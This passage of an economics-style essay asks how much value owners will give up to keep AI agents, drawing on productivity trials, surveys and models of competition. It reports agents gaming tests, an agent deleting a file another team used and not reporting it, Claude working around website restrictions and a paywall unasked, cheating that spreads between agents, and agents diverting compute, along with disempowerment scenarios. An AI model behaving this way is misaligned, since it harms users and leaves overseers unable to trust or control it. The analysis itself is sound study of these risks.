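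Most of that increase comes from two errors. The calculation leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, so it assumes that AI will pay for itself in every exposed task within ten years. It also treats a gain in output per hour as a cost saving. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for the same work, and no improvement can save more than 100%. Correcting both errors and using Acemoglu's labour share gives a gain of about 1.6%.

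That is still more than double the original, and other inputs could change too. The table shows the economy-wide ceiling under various assumptions. The bottom rows are rough estimates, because Hulten's theorem is meant for small changes.

| Assumption | Ceiling for the economy |
| --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's figures | 0.7% |
| AI saves 64% of labour costs instead of 27% | 1.6% |
| AI pays for itself in all exposed work instead of 23% of it | 2.9% |
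| Both of these | 6.8% |
| Both, and 60% of work is exposed instead of 20% | 20% |

Better performance on the same tasks would change the estimate least. Even if AI saved all the labour costs in the 4.6% of work that Acemoglu considers, the gain would be at most 2.5%. The estimate depends much more on how much work AI can do profitably, which is also its most outdated part. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 20% from GPT-4's guesses about software that did not exist yet. The Remote Labor Index has since risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Firms may be slow to act on such progress, but it makes 23% look low as a forecast for 2034.

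Other economists using similar methods get larger numbers. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, which gives a ceiling of 5% to 12% over ten years. An OECD estimate for labour productivity in the countries most exposed to AI has nearly the same range. At the low end, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. The highest of these ceilings is about eight times the lowest, but still well below those in the explosive growth models.

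Acemoglu also left out gains from better science, because he thought large ones were unlikely within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objected that if many of the gains arrive between years ten and fifteen, Acemoglu's paper is misleading even if its wording is literally correct. The tolerance ceiling also depends on who would lose those gains by giving up AI. If AI helped discover a cheaper battery, the mail-order owner could buy it whether or not AI ran the firm. V and H would both rise, and the owner's gap might not change. A country that had given up AI altogether might never get the battery unless it could import it.

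## Software work with and without AI, 2025 to 2026

In software development, researchers have tried to measure directly what an owner would lose by going back to working without AI, which economy-wide estimates don't show. They had the same people do some tasks with AI and some without.

Nearly all of this evidence is about AI-assisted work, in which a person directs the AI, reads at least some of its output and decides what to keep. The fallback is the same person working alone. In AI-run work, like that of the mail-order firm, agents do most of the job and may deliver results that nobody reads. The value gap could be larger there because the owner also saves the person's time, but the losses could be larger too.

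### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

METR ran the first of these trials between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 bug fixes, new features and other tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had defined their tasks beforehand, so they could not make AI look better by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

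In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had done so by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%. Because the trial had so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

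A task that takes an hour by hand would take about 71 minutes with AI at these rates. Someone who thinks AI saved 20% must believe the same task would have taken 89 minutes by hand. The developers recorded their own hours, so they knew roughly how long they had spent, but they misjudged the fallback of working without AI. If value is proportional to the number of tasks finished per hour, working with AI was worth 0.84 times as much as working without it, not 1.25 times as the developers thought. By their own estimate, they should have been willing to lose another 20% to keep tools that were already slowing them down.

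METR let developers work by hand even on tasks where it allowed AI, so anyone who recognized that AI was slowing them down could have avoided the slowdown. A developer might reasonably accept slower work because it is less tiring, but these developers thought they were also saving time.

Little of the lost time was agency loss in the strict sense. The AI tools of early 2025 were probably not good enough for this work. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or later models.

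### Refusing to work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

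The tolerance ceiling equals the percentage of time saved. If AI cuts the time per task by 18%, each hour produces 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as much, so the ceiling, 1 − 1/k, is also 18%. The intervals therefore allow a ceiling anywhere from zero to 38%. Like the gains that executives reported, these figures are net of any time already lost to the AI's mistakes.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

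If a developer withholds even one such task from a trial, the trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and twenty without. A trial of the first nine would find that AI saves no time, but all ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. The bias gets worse as AI improves, because there are more tasks that developers won't risk having to do without it.

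Other problems made the results harder to interpret. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while their agents ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The refusals are evidence that some developers saw a large gap between working with and without AI. METR paid $50 an hour and required developers to do about half their tasks without AI. If both halves took equally long, the pay came to $100 for each hour without AI. For those who declined, this was not enough to make up for losing AI and the bother of taking part. But METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, and some people may have found $50 too little. METR did not report how many refused.

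Developers' refusal to work without AI also reflects what they believe about its benefits, and those in the first trial believed in a gain that did not exist. Developers may also value comfort more than output. One participant in the second trial compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The employer, who pays for the work, may care more about when it is finished.

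Even so, the employer has to take these preferences into account. Suppose a developer with a salary of $150,000 produces work worth $300,000 a year with AI, after the cost of the tools, and $250,000 without it. The employer gains $150,000 with AI and $100,000 without it, so the ceiling is $50,000. If the developer would demand an extra $30,000 a year to work without AI, the $100,000 gain falls to $70,000 and the ceiling rises to $80,000, even though the AI is no more productive.

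### Speed and value

For its next study, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026 about how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

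The difference arises because people take on different tasks when they have AI. In one of METR's examples, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project.

Suppose a researcher does 40 hours of core work a week without AI, worth $4,000 to her employer. With AI, that work takes 30 hours. She spends the other ten on dashboards and similar extras, which would have taken 80 hours by hand and are worth $1,600. Her week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is working three times as fast, but the value of her work has risen only 1.4 times, from $4,000 to $5,600.

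The employer's decision depends on the second figure. Without AI, the researcher would go back to the core work rather than spend 80 hours building dashboards by hand, and the employer would lose $1,600 a week, or 29% of the current value. The speed figure would put the ceiling at 67%, or more than $3,700, because it is based on someone doing all the extras by hand if there were no AI.

The table converts the survey's medians into ceilings.

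| What respondents estimated | Multiple | Ceiling as a share of V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed in early 2026 | 3 | 67% (misleading) |
| Value in early 2026, lowest of three measures | 1.4 | 29% |
| Value in early 2026, highest of three measures | 2 | 50% |
| Value in March 2025, from memory | 1.3 | 23% |
| Value in March 2027, forecast | 2.5 | 60% |

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. The match with the lower ceiling is a coincidence, because a salary is usually smaller than the value of the work and most of the gain goes to the employer. METR considered these answers weak evidence, partly because it had used an AI model to estimate the respondents' salaries and the answers varied enormously.

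People may still be overestimating the value of AI. The respondents' figure of 1.3 for March 2025 is close to the 1.25 that developers estimated in METR's first trial, which was under way that month and found that AI slowed them down. The respondents did different work, so their estimates could be right. But if today's estimates were too high by the same factor as the developers', the range of 1.4 to 2 would shrink to about 0.94 to 1.34. The ceiling would be 26% at the top of that range, and at the bottom people would do better without AI.

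METR itself had doubts about the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two measures. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

AI can make a developer more productive while creating more work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. An employer has to subtract the cost of the extra reviews and repairs from the gains, and a developer answering a survey may not see that cost.

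### What Claude's code is worth to Anthropic

Anthropic probably uses AI in its own work as heavily as any company, and its reported gains are much larger. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

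Lines of code are an even worse guide to value than speed is. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold increase in lines of code in the second quarter. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output under a standard economic formula would be 2.8 times the old level (the square root of 8). The result changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for the rest of their work.

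Part of the increase could also come from using more lines for the same task. In METR's first trial, developers who used AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the estimate is very rough. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is about 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra lines, and researchers' output has only about doubled. Some of the extra code is also barely useful, like a tool METR's staff made to diagram how a project's tasks connect. Kwa's best guess was a gain of about 2.5 times.

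Kwa's answer was stable only because of a mathematical coincidence that holds for increases close to eightfold. At 45-fold, the same formulas give answers from about 3.7 to 12, depending on how easily code can substitute for other research work. The newer figure, though larger, is therefore a weaker guide to the value of Claude's code than the older one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the company's progress instead. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that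 AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's figures give a rough ceiling on how much misdirected work Anthropic could accept. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still progress at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The value ratio is then 2/1.2, or about 1.67, and the company could lose 40% of its faster progress to misdirected work before it would do better to give up AI. If progress were 1.3 times the old rate, the ceiling would be 18%, and at 3 times it would be 53%. This assumes the company cares only about the pace of progress, and it measures that pace after any losses already occurring.

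Researchers themselves seem to have gained far more than 1.67 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates their gain by working backwards from the doubling. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Computing power has not been growing any faster, so better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two are equally important, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Researchers also run out of easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra estimates a gain of about ten times for late 2026.

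Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve in informal emoji polls on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. If ten and twelve were value ratios, they would imply ceilings of 90% and 92%. Those ceilings would be right if the company wanted only faster researchers, but it wants better models, and researchers who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

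Anthropic's research was also still AI-assisted, even though Claude wrote nearly all the code. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described early signs of such contributions. The 40% ceiling therefore applies to researchers who work with AI and can catch some of its mistakes.

Anthropic had trouble measuring its own gain. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in its August risk report that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. In the private version, it estimated the speed-up at just below two times but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic because it was small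 and people are poor at answering such questions. The owner of a mail-order firm is unlikely to measure the gap better if a company with all this data can't tell whether its own is 20% or 50%.

### How often agents cheat

Users can also lose value when an AI agent cheats, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

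OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors") reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

To calculate agency loss from a cheating rate, we need to know how much the user loses from each cheat. If someone spots a botched job and redoes it, the loss is less than the job's value, but a deleted file could cause a much larger loss. The table shows how large the average loss per cheat could be, as a multiple of a job's value, before the user would do better with the fallback. It assumes that a faithful agent would be worth 1.4 or 2 times as much as the fallback, as in METR's survey, although most respondents were describing work they could check.

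| Model | Runs with cheating | Break-even cost per cheat if k = 1.4 | Break-even cost per cheat if k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 36 jobs | 63 jobs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 7 jobs | 12 jobs |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 3.6 jobs | 6.3 jobs |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1.5 jobs | 2.7 jobs |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.6 jobs | 1 job |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.5 jobs | 0.8 jobs |

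If jobs where the model cheats are simply worthless, the models in the first four rows are still worth using. The bottom two are not, although Grok 4.7 roughly breaks even when k is 2. If k were 10, even Gemini 3.8 Flash would be worth using. These comparisons are against working by hand, and many users would do better to switch to a model that cheats less.

There is much better evidence on how often agents misbehave than on what users do about it. Gray Swan's figures do not show that users accept a cheating rate of 50% or 60%. They were published only in December, so earlier users could not have taken them into account, and agents may cheat much more or less in ordinary work than in Gray Swan's scenarios. METR's survey asked about cases in which AI had done something harmful and tried to hide it, but METR had not analysed the answers when it published the results.

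Users may also miss some of the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for it in records of its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that the monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

AI-run work could be considerably worse than tests of single agents suggest, because agents that work together copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated.

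After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, while 32% of those that had seen nothing cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Cheating that spreads like this can quickly push losses above the ceiling. Suppose that cheated work is worthless and faithful agents would be worth twice as much as human staff, so the ceiling is 50%. A firm whose agents cheat 2% of the time is far below it. If one accepted cheat raised the rate to 94%, the owner would get about an eighth of the value human staff would provide. Testing the agents one at a time would not have led the owner to expect this.

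### Taking away part of the work

Under the staying condition, a principal either keeps the agents or leaves. In practice, principals can also keep the agents but give them less work or fewer permissions.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. *Bot Mutiny* also mentions a case in which Claude, during an internal statistics project, got past a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It continued to use Claude for research.

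The basic model would have predicted no response, because a minimal loss is far below a ceiling of 40%, or even 18%. But Anthropic only had to decide whether live internet access was worth the trouble it caused in evaluations, not whether to give up all of Claude's work. Many of those evaluations can probably run without live access.

The mail-order owner could make the same kind of calculation. Suppose the faithful value is $2 million a year, including $200,000 from web access, and the firm would earn $1 million with human staff. The agents lose $500,000 a year through dealings on the open web and $100,000 elsewhere. If the owner changes nothing, the firm earns $1.4 million, which is more than it would earn with human staff. If the owner removes web access, the faithful value falls to $1.8 million and the loss to $100,000, so the firm earns $1.7 million.

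Each permission therefore has its own ceiling, the amount it adds to the faithful value. The owner in this example would tolerate a loss of $1 million from the agents as a whole but only $200,000 from their use of the web. Removing one permission helps less when the work is hard to separate. If the agents needed the web to order stock, taking it away might cost almost as much as dismissing them, and the ceiling for web access would be close to the whole value gap. Removing permissions also works badly when losses are spread thinly over everything the agents do, because no single permission is then worth removing.

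The principal also has to know where the losses come from. The developers in METR's first trial were free to work without AI on any given task, but they still used it on enough of the wrong tasks to end up slower.

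## Competition among principals and losses that fall on others

In most of the examples so far, the mail-order owner could fall back on human staff and earn the same amount whatever other firms did. In a competitive market, that amount depends on whether rivals use AI. An owner's choice can also harm people who have no say in it.

### When rivals adopt AI

Suppose ten mail-order firms compete for the same customers. While they all use human staff, each earns its owner 80. The first firm to switch to AI agents can undercut the others, and faithful agents would earn its owner 100, so the tolerance ceiling is 20. If the agents misdirect 15, the owner still gets 85, so switching is worthwhile.

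The other owners have the same reason to switch, and prices fall once they do. Faithful agents would now earn each owner only 60. A firm that went back to human staff would earn 20, because its costs would be far above everyone else's.

| | Rivals use human staff | Rivals use AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful value V | 100 | 60 |
| Fallback H | 80 | 20 |
| Tolerance ceiling | 20 | 40 |
| Owner's income if agents misdirect 15 | 85 | 45 |

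The largest loss an owner will accept from an AI agent has doubled, while the owner's guaranteed minimum has fallen from 80 to 20. An owner does better with AI in both columns, so all of them adopt it and each ends up with 45 instead of 80, though none has made a mistake. A loss of 30 would once have sent an owner back to human staff, but now the owner keeps the AI agent and receives 30.

Misdirection by the agents accounts for 15 of the 35 that each owner has lost, and competition accounts for the other 20. As a group, the owners have a fallback of 80, because they could all return to human staff together. Their joint value gap is therefore 60 − 80, or −20, so an association that could bind all ten firms would reject even faithful agents.

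Society may still be better off with AI, because customers pay less and may gain more than the owners lose. A similar benefit would be harder to find if the principals were states competing for military power.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a case in which competition hurts workers as well as owners. In the model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages but shares the resulting loss of sales with the other firms in its sector.

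In one example, seven firms each have 100 jobs that pay $50,000. AI could do each job for $15,000, saving $35,000. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from other work or benefits, and would have spent half of the unrecovered income on the sector's goods. Each automated job therefore costs the sector $17,500 in sales, but the firm that automates it loses only $2,500 of that. The cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest.

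A firm stops automating when that cost reaches $32,500, which is what it gains from automating one more job after subtracting its own lost sales. By then it has automated 65 jobs, but the firms' combined profit would be highest if each stopped at 35. Each firm ends up about $81,000 a year better off than if none had automated, instead of the $306,000 it would have gained if they had all stopped at 35.

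The model has no misbehaving agents, but we can use it to work out how much misdirection its owners would tolerate. Rivals' automation costs each firm $975,000 in sales whether or not the firm automates too. V and H fall by the same amount, so the ceiling stays at about $1,056,000. Each owner would therefore accept more than $1 million of misdirection to keep the technology, even though each is only $81,000 richer now that every firm has it.

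Better AI makes the problem worse for the firms. Suppose AI also produces 10% more per job than a person does, and the sector has another $50 million a year in sales to outside customers. Each firm can now win sales from its rivals by automating more, but if they all do, their market shares stay the same. By Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formulas, each firm automates 78 jobs instead of 65, although 35 would still be best for the firms as a group. Each firm ends up about $160,000 worse off than if nobody had automated. Customers get more goods for their money, however, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not claim that better AI lowers total welfare.

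The firms could not easily agree to hold back, because each gains by automating more, whatever the others do. A tax of $15,000 per automated job would solve the problem in the example, since it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose. A tax on profits would not solve it, because it takes the same share of a firm's profit however many jobs the firm automates. The distortion shrinks as the number of competitors falls, and a monopolist would automate exactly the number of jobs that maximizes its profit.

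The distortion depends on how much spending the sector loses. If the owners in the basic example spent half of their savings on the sector's goods, it would disappear. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Money that leaves one sector may also go to another, which a model with a single sector can't show. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the distortion to be larger in a model with several sectors, because layoffs in each would reduce sales in the others. They also accept that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to show up as falling profits.

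### Losing the human alternative

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about competition between firms to governments and culture. They think people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that don't, and eventually be replaced by them. States that rely on people for defence or administration would likewise lose out to states that hand more power to AI.

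They argue that if people expect AI to take over accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants and firms will invest less in training them, even before AI can do the job. This expectation lowers the fallback H, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to protect people from this, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or their taxes. They compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. In bargaining theory terms, such a state would lose very little from a dispute with its citizens.

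The human fallback could weaken even while people kept their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will compete with teams of people working with AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working alone but their output drifts away from human values, important work will drift away from those values too.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that competition would leave *everyone* powerless. He points out that a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that perhaps dozens of people control them. If their AI advisers were trustworthy, the advisers would warn these people that they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. Davidson finds it more plausible that a small group would end up with power.

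The mail-order example supports this when there are few owners. Suppose there are only two firms, which agree to keep their human staff and can see each year whether the other has done so. Each then earns 80 a year. A firm that breaks the agreement earns 85 in the first year and 45 a year after that, once the other firm follows. Breaking the agreement therefore gains 5 once and loses 35 every year afterward, which is worthwhile only for an owner who values next year's money at less than an eighth of this year's.

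But the agreement fails if a firm can use AI secretly, or if the first to adopt it keeps its lead and goes on earning 85. Truthful advice would not help in either case, since both owners already know they would do better if neither used AI. Davidson's argument therefore holds only if advisers can also help owners check on one another.

In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that people with formal power often have little real power. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in it. A commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that leaders might knowingly accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a century and then gave everything to their AI. Each leader who did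 so would put pressure on the others, who would have to keep up in the short run to have any influence later.

Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the scenario, in which people who want to compete must use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends. Under the staying condition, an owner would accept this if V were more than 100 times H, and competition could produce this ratio by driving H towards zero. Davidson found the story coherent but thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely. He concluded that the argument is best understood as being about competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI.

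Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that in *Gradual Disempowerment* each change strengthens the next while people offer no effective opposition. Real societies, Jedlička argues, react to new technologies, sometimes before they arrive, and people organise to steer or resist them. For example, a movement that won a legal requirement for human staff in some jobs would keep people trained for those jobs and maintain H. The criticism is somewhat harsh, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice and coordinate. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička also thinks the reaction to AI could itself cause major social conflict.

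### Risks that fall on others

Owners may also accept risks that society should not. Suppose that the value gap is 20 and that AI agents might cause a disaster costing the firm 200 and society as a whole 10,000, including the firm's own loss. If the agents cause no other losses, the firm keeps them as long as

p × 200 ≤ 20,

where p is the chance of the disaster. It therefore accepts a risk of up to 10%. If the firm's 20 is the only benefit, the most that society should accept is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. At a risk of 10%, society can expect to lose 1,000 for a gain of 20.

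Ordinary misdirection makes the firm more cautious, because both kinds of loss come out of the same gap. With d for the disaster's cost to the firm, the staying condition becomes

L + p × d ≤ V − H.

If agents already misdirect 15, the firm will accept a disaster risk of only 2.5%. Competition raises the risk it will accept. When rivals' adoption raises the gap from 20 to 40, the firm will accept a 20% risk from otherwise faithful agents. With a gap of 200, it would accept a certain disaster, since it would be no worse off than with human staff.

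Society can justify more risk when customers also gain. If they gained 80 from the firm's use of AI, society's limit would be 1% instead of 0.2%. A law that made the firm pay for the whole disaster would also bring the firm's limit closer to society's, but only to the extent that the firm could pay, and a firm with assets of 200 can lose at most 200.

Principals may disregard even a disaster that would hit them as hard as anyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would harm all competitors equally. The harm cancels out of each competitor's decision about when to deploy its system, so a larger catastrophe deters them no more than a smaller one.

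Suppose, for example, that two companies would each gain 20 by deploying a system, but if either does so, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 10,000. A company that expects its rival to deploy faces an expected loss of 100 whether or not it deploys too, so it is better off deploying and gaining 20. If both held back, each would give up the 20 but avoid the expected loss of 100. This assumes that the second system adds no risk. If it raised the chance of disaster to 2%, deploying it would add 100 to the company's expected loss, which is more than the 20 it would gain, so the company should hold back.

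### Pinter's model of diversion

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also studies how competition and shared risk affect AI agents that divert computing capacity to raise their own scores. A firm's owner cannot control this diversion. The owner cares only about profit, while the agent cares about both profit and its score.

Write a for the capacity the agent uses productively and b for the capacity it diverts. The agent chooses b to maximise

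m × profit(a) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀).

Here ψ (psi) is the weight the agent gives its score, b₀ determines how quickly the benefit of further diversion declines, and m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for the risk of a common disaster. The agent diverts capacity until diverting one more unit would add no more to its score than the same unit would otherwise add to expected profit. If ψ is small enough, the agent diverts nothing, even though its aims differ from the owner's.

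Prices discourage diversion. When agents across the economy divert more, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until everyone has a job. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. With parameter values from one of Pinter's examples, diverting half of all capacity would raise the profit from another unit of useful AI by 74%. Most of this increase comes from the scarcity of useful AI, since profit would rise by 59% even if wages did not change.

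Shared risk weakens this discipline. Diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output, for instance because one firm's agents attack another firm. The disaster would reduce profits but leave the agents' scores unchanged. As a disaster becomes more likely, m falls, and useful work becomes less attractive compared with raising the score.

Agents' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If agents expect little diversion elsewhere, they find useful work worthwhile because they think their firms will probably keep their profits. If they expect a lot, the score matters more to them because they think the profits will probably be lost anyway. In Pinter's example, a disaster would destroy 99% of output, and there are three equilibria, in each of which agents divert as much as they expect others to. The expected output in the table is calculated from his formulas,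 on a scale where an economy without diversion produces 100.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Expected output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 14% | 86 |
| 35% | 83% | 17 |
| 87% | 99% | 1.5 |

The agents have the same aims and technology in every row. The middle equilibrium is unstable because a small change in expectations would lead away from it. If agents gave about 18% more weight to their scores, the low-diversion equilibrium would disappear, leaving only the high-diversion one. If the risk of disaster did not depend on diversion, there could be only one equilibrium.

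### Too much AI capacity, or too little

With only one industry, owners in Pinter's model install too much AI if the economy is in a stable equilibrium with some diversion. An owner who adds capacity ignores that it raises wages, which weakens the discipline on all agents. The owner also ignores that it increases shared risk, which makes a disaster more likely and encourages still more diversion. In one example, people would be best off with 14% less capacity than the market installs.

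With two industries, owners may install too little AI capacity. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes consumer devices. Extra AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce, so software prices rise and the agents there return to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other. A small tax on AI capacity makes people better off if it applies to the industry with more diversion and worse off if it applies to the other. Owners no longer install too little if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

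Owners can also pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests. When all firms check more, useful output and wages rise, but higher wages make useful AI less profitable, so more checking does not always make people better off. Pinter finds that moving a little spending from AI capacity to checking does make people better off, because it reduces diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

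Putting many firms' agents under one controller could help or harm. The controller would consider that diversion endangers all its clients, but also that diversion lowers the wages they pay.

Pinter asked four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for realistic values. Each model assessed an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms three times. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium, in which the chance of a common disaster within a year is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

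The low level of diversion is mostly an input, because Pinter asked most of the models how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. The finding that there is no second, worse equilibrium also depends on the models' guesses about disasters. The models supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a disaster was about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also produce three equilibria from values within the ranges in a single response. The survey omitted some important quantities, such as how quickly the benefit of further diversion declines.

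### If owners could leave

In Pinter's model, firms cannot produce without AI, so H is zero, and the agent's reward rule is fixed. The owner's alternatives therefore do not affect diversion. If the principal could leave, the agent would have to keep its diversion below the tolerance ceiling to stay in use.

Owners might stay in the high-diversion equilibrium even if they could use human staff instead. On a scale where agents that diverted nothing would earn an owner 100 before any disaster, agents in this equilibrium earn 67. Suppose human staff would earn 30. The disaster would hit human-run firms too, so an owner can expect to keep only about 2% of profits with either choice, or 1.5 with AI and 0.7 with human staff. Each owner therefore keeps using AI, although if they all switched to human staff, the risk would disappear and each would keep 30.

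If human staff would earn 80, owners would leave the high-diversion equilibrium, where agents earn 67. That equilibrium could not last, even if the owners made no agreement with one another. The low-diversion equilibrium could last, since agents there earn 99 before any disaster. But competition might remove the protection that the option of human staff gives owners. Among the ten mail-order firms, competition reduced what human staff would earn from 80 to 20, so owners would stay in the high-diversion equilibrium.
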